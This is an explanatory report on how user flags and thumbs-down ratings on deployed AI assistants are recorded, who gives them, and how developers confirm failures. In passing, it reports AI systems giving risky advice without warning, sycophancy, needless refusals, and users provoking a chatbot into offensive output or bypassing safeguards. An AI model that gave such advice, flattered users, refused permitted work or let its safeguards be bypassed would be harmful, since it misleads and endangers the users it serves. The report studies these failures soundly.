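# What user flags reveal and distort about the failures of deployed AI models

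## What a user flag records and how it reaches the developer

A user flag is a mark that a user puts on an AI system's answer because they think it is bad or harmful. In chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, users usually do this by clicking a thumbs-down icon under the answer, and many products also have a form for reporting harmful content. Developers collect flags because their own tests cover only the situations the testers thought of, and users encounter others. They count flags to compare one version of a model with the next, read some to find out what went wrong, and sometimes use them in training.

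A flag is weaker evidence than it looks. Few users flag anything, those who do can be wrong about the answer, and information can be lost or added at several points before anyone reads the record. How much a flag reveals also depends a good deal on what the button saves.

### What the buttons store

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a rating, but only the thumbs-down is also a user flag, because it marks an output as bad. Reports have no positive version, and to send one, the user opens a form and usually picks a reason. A rating or a report may come with a box for a comment in the user's own words.

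One of the fuller public descriptions of the resulting record is IBM's *Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback*, the documentation for a chat window that companies can put on their own websites. Each press sends the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Feedback type | Positive or negative |
| Message ID | Which answer the user rated |
| Session ID | Which conversation it came from |
| Message content | The text of the rated answer |
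| Conversation history | The earlier messages |
| Categories | Any reasons the user ticked |
| Comment | Any free text |
| Timestamp | When the user sent the feedback |

The website's owner can add data about the user. The list has no field for the model's version or for whether the user checked the answer. Anyone comparing versions would have to work out which one was used from the time or the message ID. In IBM's sample settings, a thumbs-down opens a short list of reasons ("Inaccurate", "Too long" and so on) but a thumbs-up opens nothing, so a developer who copies the sample won't learn why users approve of an answer.

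Other schemas record less. For Dialogflow, Google's tool for building chatbots, Google Cloud's *Class AnswerFeedback (2.6.0)* defines only a rating, a reason and a custom rating of up to 1,024 characters, all optional. According to Adobe's *Feedbacks*, a chatbot's owner sees one row per rated exchange, with the question, the answer, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, any comment and the time the rating last changed.

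In all of these, the thumb is attached to one answer. In other systems it may be attached to the whole conversation, even when the screen suggests otherwise. GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, a design plan for the software company's assistant, shows thumbs on each response but adds two new fields, the feedback's type and time, to the record of the chat. ChatBotKit, a service for building chatbots, takes votes on whole conversations and counts a downvote as −100 unless the developer sets another value. If a user downvotes a conversation with nine sound answers and one that cites an invented court case, a reviewer has to guess which of the ten answers prompted the vote.

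A thumbs up or down on a single answer can also submit the rest of the chat as feedback. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years when a user presses either thumb in Claude. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out of training. The full conversation is useful to a reviewer, who can rarely judge an answer without the question.

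### Automatic flags and implicit feedback

The same companies' documents also use "flagged" in a different sense, for an automatic flag that software sets when a message matches a category of risk, without any user complaint. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a classifier that returns a field named "flagged" along with scores for each category of harm. The guide warns that even a refusal can trigger the flag, presumably because a refusal to help build a weapon still mentions the weapon. Many of the alerts in products for schools are also automatic flags.

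A user flag reports a problem with the model, whereas an automatic flag often concerns the user's conduct. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists separate retention periods for the two. If automated systems flag a chat as breaking the company's usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, while thumbs feedback falls under a five-year rule.

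Implicit feedback consists of signs of satisfaction or trouble in what users do or write next, such as rephrasing the question, correcting the model, or giving up. GitLab plans to combine thumbs ratings with such signals, including the last action in the chat and the time the user took to give feedback, in a single "sentiment score". The score would also include the assistant's response time, so it could mix slow replies with deliberate complaints. If a dashboard highlights chats with low scores, staff may well call those flagged too. A statistic about "flagged conversations" therefore means very little unless the reader knows which of these processes produced it.

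### From failure to record

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant about a lease, and the assistant gives the notice period as one month when the lease sets three. The developer will learn of this error through a flag only if a series of steps all succeed.

The answer a user sees on the screen may differ from what the model wrote. IBM warns that a customer's application can reformat, sanitise or filter a response before displaying it, and that the feedback record then holds the altered text. IBM suggests storing both versions. Without the original, a reviewer could blame the model for an error that a filter introduced.

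Next the tenant has to notice the fault. One month is as plausible as three, and someone who trusts the answer will not open the lease to check. Faults missed at this step are probably the worst loss on the path, because better buttons or databases cannot recover a complaint that nobody thought to make. This step also adds false flags, since a tenant who misremembers the lease may mark a correct answer as wrong.

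A tenant who notices the error must also blame the model before flagging it. Many people will assume that they worded the question badly or that the scan of the lease was poor, and ask again, which leaves implicit feedback but no flag. Others blame the model for things it did not cause, such as a slow connection, an outdated page from a search tool, or a restriction the operator imposed. These complaints may point to real faults in the product, but they should not be counted as failures of the model.

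Users can flag an answer only if the interface shows them a feedback button. According to Google Cloud's *Answer feedback*, Dialogflow developers must first switch on both conversation history and answer feedback. In the Playground, OpenAI's test environment for developers, members of an organisation see a thumbs-down only if the organisation has enabled it. IBM's web chat had feedback off by default until a recent update. GitLab's design puts the icons at the bottom of the most recent response, so a user who discovers a mistake two questions later would find them under a different answer. Anyone who knows that pressing the button sends the whole conversation, including details such as their rent or a quarrel with their landlord, also has a reason not to press it.

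If a form opens, the tenant picks a category. IBM's sample list includes "Inaccurate", which fits this case. An answer that encouraged self-harm would have to go under "Other", with every other problem the designer did not foresee. Users also choose categories loosely. Someone who ticks "Incomplete" because the answer left out the correct notice period has put a factual error in the wrong category, and only a comment could correct that.

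A working feedback button does not guarantee that the developer gets a usable record. Before its update, IBM's web chat did not keep feedback on IBM's servers, so customers who had not built separate storage had no lasting record of it. ChatBotKit limits how often a user can upvote the same conversation, and when the limit applies it reports success without recording the repeat vote. That is a sensible guard against ballot-stuffing, but a developer who counts the reported successes will get a higher total than the database holds. On a forum for ServiceNow, a maker of workplace software, an administrator posting as DREX asked which tables held the thumbs and comments that a bot was already collecting. One forum post proves little about how common this problem is.

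Privacy rules also remove some information, for good reasons. Anthropic excludes raw content from connectors, which link to services such as Google Drive, from its feedback data unless the user has copied it into the chat. If the tenant's lease came through a connector, a reviewer would see "one month" but have no lease to check it against. Anthropic also removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This presumably makes it hard to tell whether forty flags came from one irritated person or forty different people.

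After that, someone has to choose which records to read. Adobe's screen lets staff filter them by date, rating, question, answer or comment text. But a reviewer who searches the comments for the word "wrong" will miss every user who pressed the icon without leaving a comment.

Often nobody reads the individual record, because the developer wants only the total. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving a candidate model to a small number of users and looking at aggregate thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI has also used thumbs data as a reward signal, the score that tells a model in training which answers to make more likely. In both uses, the tenant's complaint is combined with other users' ratings. OpenAI justifies using this data by saying that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". That is plausible, but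 the problem could be a slow connection as well as a wrong notice period.

### Flag precision and flag recall

Two measures help to pin down such claims. Flag precision is the share of flags that point to a real failure of the model. Flag recall is the share of real failures that receive a flag. Take 1,000 answers, with invented numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 12 | 88 | 100 |
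| No failure | 8 | 892 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and recall is 12 out of 100, or 12%. At first the developer knows only the bottom row, 20 flags on 1,000 answers. The developer can find the precision by checking those 20 answers, which takes an afternoon. Recall is much harder to measure because the 88 missed failures are among the 980 answers that nobody flagged. Finding out how many there are requires a random audit, which checks answers drawn at random from all traffic.

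OpenAI's "usually" is a claim about precision. It would hold in this table, but it doesn't cover recall, which can fall while precision rises. Suppose the designer moves the thumbs-down into a menu, and only the five angriest users still flag a response, each for a real failure. Precision rises to 100%, but recall falls to 5%, so the developer learns about fewer failures than before.

Overall recall can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. Suppose the 100 failures are 20 needless refusals and 80 factual errors, and users flag 10 of the refusals and 2 of the errors. Refusals would then look like the main problem, outnumbering factual errors five to one among the valid flags, even though factual errors are four times as common.

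Both measures depend on what the flag is attached to. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a conversation of five answers and one was wrong, the flag is correct for the conversation. If the developer then copies it onto each answer, one flag is true and four are false, and the precision is 20% only because the flag was copied.

### Rules that require a reporting button

Most thumbs are there because a company wanted them, but reporting channels are sometimes required, and the rule that reaches the most ordinary developers may be a condition for selling apps. 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023) reported that Google announced in October 2023 that apps with generative AI would need a way to report offensive output, similar to what it already required for content that users post. Under Google's *AI-Generated Content*, as it stood in April 2026,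 such apps "must contain in-app user reporting or flagging features" that work without leaving the app, and developers "should" use the reports to inform filtering and moderation. A developer who includes the feature but ignores every report therefore arguably complies with the policy.

According to Google's explanatory page, the policy covers chatbots in which conversation is a central feature, image generators, and apps that make voice or video recordings of real people. It excludes apps that only summarise, productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature (drafting emails, for example), and apps that merely host AI content. The duty also concerns offensive content, and the examples given include deepfake sexual material, scams and encouragement of self-harm, but nothing like a wrong notice period.

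Chinese law imposes a stricter form of this duty. Article 15 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of public generative AI services to set up easy portals for complaints and reports. They must also publish the procedure and the time limits for responding, and tell people the outcome, none of which Google asks for. A provider that must answer each complaint has to process it, so at least in principle, reports should not be stored without being read.

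Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a second set of Chinese rules, in force since 15 July 2026, for AI companions and other services that simulate a human personality for ongoing emotional interaction. Article 21 repeats the requirement for convenient entry points, stated procedures and deadlines. Providers must also submit safety assessments to the authorities before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments must cover how the provider handles complaints and reports. The new rules do not cover customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools, though the 2023 measures still apply to those that serve the public. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) where no other law sets a penalty, but regulators can also order a provider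 to stop the service.

In Australia, eSafety's *Online Safety Designated Internet Services Class 1A Class 1B Industry Standard 2024* (2024) has a section on mechanisms for users to report and complain to providers. The standard, which took effect on 22 December 2024, targets child sexual abuse and pro-terror material and is much narrower than the Chinese duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued eSafety Commissioner regulatory guidance for compliance with Online Safety Industry Standard* lists "certain platforms deploying or distributing generative AI models" among the services the standard covers.

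American statutes also use the word "reporting", which can be confusing because it may refer to reports that companies send to the government. California's companion chatbot law requires operators to send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, but a law can require such reports without requiring a way for users to flag responses. *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (Levi, McTigue and Slawe, 2025) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the Virginia legislature, sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and most of these laws concentrate on emotional harm such as dependence and self-harm. Developers have to check state by state whether a law also requires operators to take complaints from users.

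## Who flags, who stays silent, and why

Most users never tell the developer what they thought of an answer. In the few chat products with published figures, between one answer in 200 and one in 20 gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This low response rate is a problem mainly because the people who respond aren't a fair sample of all users, so the interactions they flag differ from the rest. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias.

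### Published response rates

Google's engineers use a coding assistant called Cider Chat, which has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every response. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied the tool's logs from March to May 2025. The sample was 372 people drawn at random from those who had sent more than ten requests, so it leaves out anyone who tried the tool briefly and gave up.

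Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022, partly to gather research data. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, all from users who had agreed to share them.

A third figure comes from Cisco, the network equipment company. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) give a range for language models in commercial use but do not name the products. They cite an earlier "defensive publication" from their own company, a disclosure that stops others from patenting a method.

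| Product | Users who ever rated | Conversations with a rating | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cider Chat, 2025 | Not given | 2% | 0.6% |
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | 31% | 19% | About 4.5% |
| Deployments cited by Cisco | Not given | Not given | 0.5% to 5% |

The columns measure different things and are easy to confuse. In BlenderBot's case, 31% of users rated at least one answer, while 4.5% of answers got a rating. Its conversations averaged about 23 messages, so each user had many chances to leave a rating. Even per answer, BlenderBot's rate is more than seven times Cider Chat's. This may be because people who visit an experimental chatbot out of curiosity probably have more time to rate answers than an engineer with a broken build, but the two products differ in too many other ways to be sure.

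There is less evidence about the biggest assistants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report on 563,612 Claude interactions that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, 79.8% of them positive, and warn that the people who rate are a self-selected group. Calculating a response rate from that count would require the total number of interactions over the same period.

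The closest figure for ChatGPT comes from an Australian National University survey of 526 users in May 2023, reported in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). Of these users, 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point, and more than half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are not response rates, so they can't be compared directly with Google's 0.6%. The researchers were looking for people who had given feedback, so they recruited partly on forums for AI enthusiasts and screened other respondents with a question about feedback. The answers also rely on memory, and someone who rates one answer in a session of twenty can truthfully say that they give feedback every time they use ChatGPT.

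Users comment on answers in their own words much more often than they press feedback buttons. When Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the mood of users' follow-up messages, it rated about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, together about thirteen times the number that got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The two public counts of such implicit feedback differ widely. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in the same collection. The counts probably differ so much because they define feedback differently, so neither is much help in estimating how often people would press a button.

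### Why people flag

Morandi and Viswanathan write that users give feedback because something delighted them or, far more often, because something broke. The BlenderBot data partly support this. Users gave about as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down, although paid reviewers judged only about a sixth of the bot's messages to be bad. If the reviewers' judgments on samples of each type hold for the rest, about 32% of the rated messages were bad, against 17.5% of the unrated ones. On that estimate, users were roughly twice as likely to rate a bad message, up or down, as a good one.

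Complaints can be overrepresented in Claude's ratings even though a high share of them are thumbs-up. If 95% of Claude's answers satisfied people, a sample with 20% thumbs-down would show dissatisfaction at four times the actual rate.

Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 people in their survey who had written comments to ChatGPT's developer why they did it. The most common motive by a good margin was to contribute to the development of AI, followed by commenting on their own use of the product, reporting bugs and suggesting features. This ranking may not hold for people who only click thumbs up or down, because the respondents were early adopters who had taken the trouble to write, and "I wanted to help" is a more flattering answer than "I was annoyed".

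Social or ethical concerns came last among the listed motives, even though OpenAI invited reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT in 2022 and ran a contest with prizes of $500 in API credits. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design of the feedback features steers people towards feedback on performance. Another reason may be that most users seldom see anything harmful. BlenderBot's users marked only about 0.1% of its messages as inappropriate.

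Protecting other people is a stronger motive for flagging on social media. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag posts there, identifies reciprocity as one reason. Users flag to help others and hope that others will do the same for them. This motive may carry over poorly to an AI assistant. A hateful post stays up for the next visitor, but a bad answer in a private chat has usually had its effect by the time the user flags it. The flag helps other people only if the developer changes something, and the user will rarely find out whether that happened.

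Some users flag content to protest the rules. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, argued that the meaning of a flag on social media is "anything but straightforward", even though platforms cite flags to justify removing content. One difficulty is that a flag gives people no way to say they object to the rules themselves, and the same is true of a thumbs-down. A novelist who thinks an assistant is too prudish may give a thumbs-down to a refusal that followed the developer's policy exactly, and the record will look like any other complaint about a bad answer. Nobody seems to have counted these protest votes for chatbots.

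There is even less evidence on habit. Of the 400 people in the ChatGPT survey who had used the thumbs, 23 said they did so every time they used the product, which sounds more like habit than a reaction to particular answers. Other people flag as a prank.

### Why people stay silent

Only 78 people in the ChatGPT survey explained why they had never given feedback. Of these, 27 did not know they could, 21 lacked the time or interest, 17 were satisfied and saw no need, and 7 were unsure how to do it. One was dissatisfied and doubted that feedback would lead to improvements.

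That last number is surprisingly low, because doubt is common among people who report abuse on social media. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* takes its title from the phrase writers and journalists used to describe their experience of reporting. Unlike the 78 ChatGPT users, those people had tried it. Perhaps doubt mostly silences people who have already sent a few reports and heard nothing. ChatGPT users would have some reason to doubt, since only 17 of the 152 who had written comments had received any follow-up. When asked whether OpenAI had addressed their reason for writing, almost half of the commenters neither agreed nor disagreed, which is unsurprising if no one had told them.

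Nam and colleagues think Google's engineers leave failures unflagged because flagging takes effort and they lack the motivation to interrupt their work. The logs don't record reasons, so this is an interpretation, but it fits how the engineers behaved. An engineer who types that the fix didn't work gets another attempt, while pressing the thumbs-down brings no benefit that day. Conversations with a negative mood lasted about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones, so many annoyed users evidently kept trying.

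Engineers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the tool at all in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, and people drop tools for many reasons besides bad answers. Still, some of the people with the worst experiences may be gone before anyone asks them.

About a fifth of the ChatGPT survey's respondents had shared feedback about the product on other channels, most often X (formerly Twitter), followed by Facebook and Reddit. A developer that reads only its own database will miss this feedback, though the people who post in public are also self-selected.

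The effect of privacy concerns is harder to assess. *Cleaning Up the Streets* found that social media users see privacy risks and mental effort as drawbacks of flagging. The privacy risk could be greater with an assistant, since a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down can share the whole conversation. The reasons listed in the ChatGPT survey's results include neither privacy nor having worded the question badly. Anyone who stayed silent for those reasons had to choose "other", which five people chose, or a less accurate answer. It is therefore unknown how many users blame themselves instead of the model.

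### How flaggers differ from other users

In the ChatGPT survey, people with more experience of AI were more likely to give feedback. Frequent users, especially daily ones, were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Both associations were weak (Cramér's V of 0.17 and 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1). Still, developers may hear more about the faults that bother programmers who use the model every day than about those that stop beginners.

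Age had less effect. Respondents under 35 were somewhat more confident that they could judge an AI system, but the different kinds of feedback were spread fairly evenly across demographic groups, except that region had an association of 0.19 with writing comments. The respondents were mostly young, mostly men and more than half from continental Europe, so the survey is weak evidence about older people or people in most of Asia. Cooper and Zafiroglu say it represents neither ChatGPT's users nor the subset who give feedback.

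The evidence on language is worse, because the people recruited through Prolific, a paid survey service, had to be fluent in English. Even so, language was among the most common barriers respondents reported to using ChatGPT or giving feedback. People who find language a serious obstacle are probably missing from the survey, and they may be missing from the flags too.

Evidence on how flagging differs between cultures is also lacking. The PRISM dataset (Kirk et al., 2024) shows how ratings of AI answers vary between people. But the researchers recruited the raters, so the dataset doesn't show which of them would have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down without being asked. Two groups could have identical tastes and still send very different numbers of complaints because one considers complaining rude or pointless.

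How people treat the bot also affects how often they flag its replies. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Users rated about 5% of the bot's messages in ordinary conversations and about 3% in adversarial ones. Paid reviewers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages in adversarial conversations to be inappropriate, four times the share in ordinary ones, yet users marked about 0.1% as inappropriate in both. Someone who has been goading a chatbot into saying something offensive has little reason to report it when it does. User flags would therefore be a bad way to find out how easily people can provoke a model.

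The largest reported differences are between topics. According to Morandi and Viswanathan, the topic with the highest response rate can get 10 to 30 times as many ratings per interaction as the one with the lowest. If that is typical, most flags on a dashboard come from a handful of topics. But this figure comes from the same company publication as the 0.5% to 5% range, and independent numbers would help.

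A few people may also account for much of the feedback. *The User Feedback on SentiWordNet* (2013) describes 3,510 corrections and confirmations that visitors sent to an online dictionary of positive and negative words. They came from 1,209 internet addresses, and a small number of those addresses sent a large share of the entries, following a power law. The dictionary is very different from a modern assistant, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could plausibly follow the same pattern.

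As of 2024, Cooper and Zafiroglu found no freely available figures on how many ChatGPT users give feedback or what they are like. Companies could fill much of this gap without a survey if they compared people who flag with people who don't, by country, interface language and length of use, and published the totals.

### How the interface changes the sample

Users give much more feedback when they are asked for it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a trial of an AI agent for analysing genetic data. The researchers asked 11 users to submit feedback after each completed analysis and received 96 submissions over 111 conversations, a rate of 86.5%. The least responsive participant's rate was two-thirds. One analysis could span several conversations, so the researchers treat the overall rate as a lower bound on the share of analyses with feedback. Trial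 participants are much easier to persuade than the public, but a low response rate is clearly not a fixed trait of users.

The timing of a feedback prompt also determines which interactions end up in the data. In 2023, ChatGPT asked users who had regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same, and 63% of the survey's respondents had answered that question at least once. People usually regenerate an answer because the first one fell short, so the prompt mostly collects opinions on interactions that were already going badly. Developers shouldn't pool these opinions with ratings that users volunteered.

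*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser add-on for donating chats to research. Users can give each response a thumbs up or down as it appears, or open the add-on afterwards and rate the whole conversation. Its developers point out that rating on the spot can be easier because users don't have to reread the chat. They do not mention that users who wait may have found out by then whether the advice worked. In 2023, ChatGPT did not let users revise feedback once they had sent it, so someone who praised a travel itinerary and later missed a train because of it could not withdraw the praise.

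The visibility of feedback features should also affect who flags. Of the 78 silent ChatGPT users, 34 either did not know about the features or were unsure how to use them. A larger button or a short explanation might reach them, but would do little for someone who doesn't care. In a nationally representative survey by the Turing Institute, cited by the British research centre REPHRAIN, 69% thought social media platforms should make it easier to report harmful content. The new flags would come from a different group of people, though, and a rise in flags after such a redesign would not be evidence that the model had got worse.

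Menus shape what people can complain about. Crawford and Gillespie, quoted in the blog post *Reading list* (2014), say that flags offer only "a narrow vocabulary of complaint". Users cannot show how concerned they are, or mark something as troubling but worth keeping. BlenderBot's published data sort the thumbs-down into nonsensical, off topic, inappropriate and other. The table has no separate row for false statements, so it does not show whether users filed them under "nonsensical" or "other", or did not flag them. Between May 2023 and May 2024, ChatGPT began to offer categories after a thumbs-down, where it had previously shown a text box. Ticking a category is quicker than writing, so people who would not have typed a comment may now give feedback.

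Some researchers are trying to make detailed feedback easier to give. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes a test in which 20 people did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, an interface with added aids for users who struggle to explain what is wrong. A one-hour session can show whether such aids help people who have agreed to take part, but not how many ordinary users would try them.

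Finally, some clicks are mistakes. In the SentiWordNet data, 63.7% of the entries repeated the dictionary's existing values exactly. Visitors may have agreed with those values, but according to the report, some may have clicked carelessly on the submission form. With chat assistants, too, a stray tap on a phone leaves the same record as a considered judgement. There seems to be no published misclick rate for any of these assistants. Where the interface lets people change a rating, a developer could roughly estimate the misclick rate by counting how many users reverse a rating within a few seconds.

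## Turning flags into confirmed failures

Flags can uncover failures that nobody thought to test for, and some users know the subject better than the testers do. But flags come from a small and unrepresentative group of users, and some are mistakes. Someone still has to find out whether the model failed, why it failed, and how many other people got the same bad answer without flagging it.

### Failures that tests miss

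*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour in software during ordinary use. Twitter said it had tested its image-cropping tool for bias before using it, yet users found that it favoured white faces and cropped out Black ones. They posted test images and checked each other's results. The paper also cites a team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system, then learned after launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

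They say such misses happen because testers may lack the background to recognise a fault, and because some faults appear only when people use a system in ways its makers did not foresee. The cases don't show how often users' suspicions are right, because the researchers began with well-known examples and searched the news for more. None of the 15 cases involves a chat assistant. Users in these cases could often see and test each other's complaints, whereas a thumbs-down goes only to the developer. Even when users complain in public, they may not share a goal, as *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) points out, so someone still has to turn their posts into a finding.

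Chat assistants have since produced similar cases. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users complained in August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. The company's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers eventually found three bugs in the systems that run Claude. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour.

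Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. One was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. Anthropic says the users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems.

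A wave of complaints may not have a single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI assigned engineers full-time to investigate reports that its coding agent, Codex, was getting worse. The engineers found several small faults but nothing that would explain a steady decline.

### What users complain about

Feedback menus restrict what users can say, so complaints made without one are also useful. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyzes Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025, with 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments after filtering. A language model extracted the risks users described and sorted them into seven categories from NIST, the US standards institute.

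| NIST category | Typical complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Invented facts, inconsistent work, misunderstood requests | 58.4% |
| Accountable and transparent | Confusing features, unanswered feedback | 16.4% |
| Secure and resilient | Disruptions, easily bypassed safeguards | 9.3% |
| Safe | Dangerous advice, emotional dependence | 6.4% |
| Fair | Stereotypes, unequal treatment | 4.5% |
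| Privacy | Use and retention of personal data | 3.9% |
| Explainable | Unclear reasoning | 1.2% |

These are shares of complaints, not of failures. Li and colleagues suggest that users report few privacy and explainability problems because these are harder to see than a wrong answer. Users may underreport dangerous advice for the same reason. One user reported that ChatGPT had suggested switching off a browser protection across a whole website without mentioning the security risk. That user knew enough to object, but a beginner might have followed the advice without noticing a problem to report.

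ChatGPT also drew more complaints about safety than chance would predict, Gemini more about privacy, and Claude more about disruptions. These differences may reflect who uses each product and for what, as well as how the models behave. The sample consists of top-ranking Reddit posts and their comments, so it favours popular complaints. The sorting is also imperfect, since the language model's category labels matched the researchers' on only 87% of a 200-entry test set.

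### Whether feedback adds anything new

If a strong model could find its own mistakes, developers would need user feedback less. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether one can in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using follow-up messages in which users object to an answer. These messages count as implicit feedback in this report, not as flags.

OpenAI's o3 model answered 500 difficult questions, such as programming problems and logic puzzles. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then made four faulty versions of each answer by reversing cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a logical condition. Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each of the 2,000 faulty answers, in the style of a hurried user.

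A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error. The researchers used both Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B to revise the answers. They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from a public collection of chats.

| Faults and reviser | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it |
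|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Complaints that included instructions for fixing the planted error raised the share of errors fixed by 9 to 32 percentage points. Complaints that only named the problem raised it by 6 to 17 points, and those that stated only that the answer was wrong raised it by 3 to 10. But for reversed cause and effect, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 79.6% of the errors after a bare "wrong", instead of 84.8%. A thumbs-down with no comment carries about as much information as a bare "wrong", so the gains from that type of complaint are probably the best guide to what a thumbs-down can add.

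The researchers also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed a planted error, the judge chose that revision in 55% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 81% of Qwen's. For real complaints, the figures were only 34% and 54%. Yet when the judge compared the original answers with the corrupted ones, which differed in little except the planted error, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time. It seems to overlook the error when the two versions also differ in wording and layout.

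The paper's title overstates the result, since Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the planted errors without help. The results on real complaints are also weaker than they look. The checker judged whether a revision addressed the complaint, which favours a revision written with the complaint in view, even if the user was wrong. Agreement between human annotators and the checker, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.81 on planted errors but 0.24 on real complaints. The planted errors therefore give better evidence that complaints help and that judges can miss the benefit.

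### Checking the flags

Reviewers begin by removing duplicates. A user who presses the thumbs-down twice and then sends a report has made one complaint. But if two users independently report the same fault, reviewers should keep both records, because the second is evidence that the fault recurs.

The reviewer then reads the whole conversation, because a dose that looks dangerous for an adult may be correct for the patient described six messages earlier. Yeo's *LLM Safety in an Educational Context* reports from interviews with educators in Singapore that teachers also need context to tell a student's real distress from mischief. OpenAI's Codex users complained that tasks took too long even though measured response times had improved. When the engineers read some of the conversations, they noticed that the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

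Comments help, but users often can't explain what bothers them. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 11 people look for harmful output from an image generator, and all of them struggled to say what was wrong and why. One noticed that every picture of "poor people" showed the same style of dress but did not know how to describe the problem. The researchers also interviewed seven industry practitioners, who wanted to know what the user saw, why it seemed harmful and to whom.

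Deng and colleagues built a reporting form around those questions and added a question about what the output would look like if the problem were fixed. The answer shows what the user objected to, so it helps even if the developer never adopts the suggestion. In a trial, 45 people used the system for three weeks, and practitioners who reviewed their reports found them useful. The participants had training and a detailed form, so their reports are probably much better than the usual comment under a thumbs-down.

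### Reproducing the answer

The next step is to send the model the same conversation and see whether the fault returns. One attempt is rarely enough, because the same prompt can work on one request and fail on the next, as happened during Claude's problems in 2025. If a fault randomly affects 0.8% of requests, a reviewer has about an 8% chance of seeing it in ten tries and needs about 300 tries for a 90% chance.

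Engineers also have to match the conditions in which the user saw the failure. A reply in *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, asks the user to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send the session's ID. That gives engineers a clean example, but it would not have exposed the Claude Code bug that affected only sessions left idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments at Anthropic also made that bug hard to reproduce at first. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the product displays the model's reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested versions built for outside users. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version. OpenAI had already moved its staff to the same setup as outside users during the Codex investigation, and changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a conversation to the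 hardware that ran it.

Personalisation makes failures even harder to reproduce. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how people interact with personalised tools. A reviewer who reruns a prompt without the user's saved preferences may get a good answer even if the user got a bad one.

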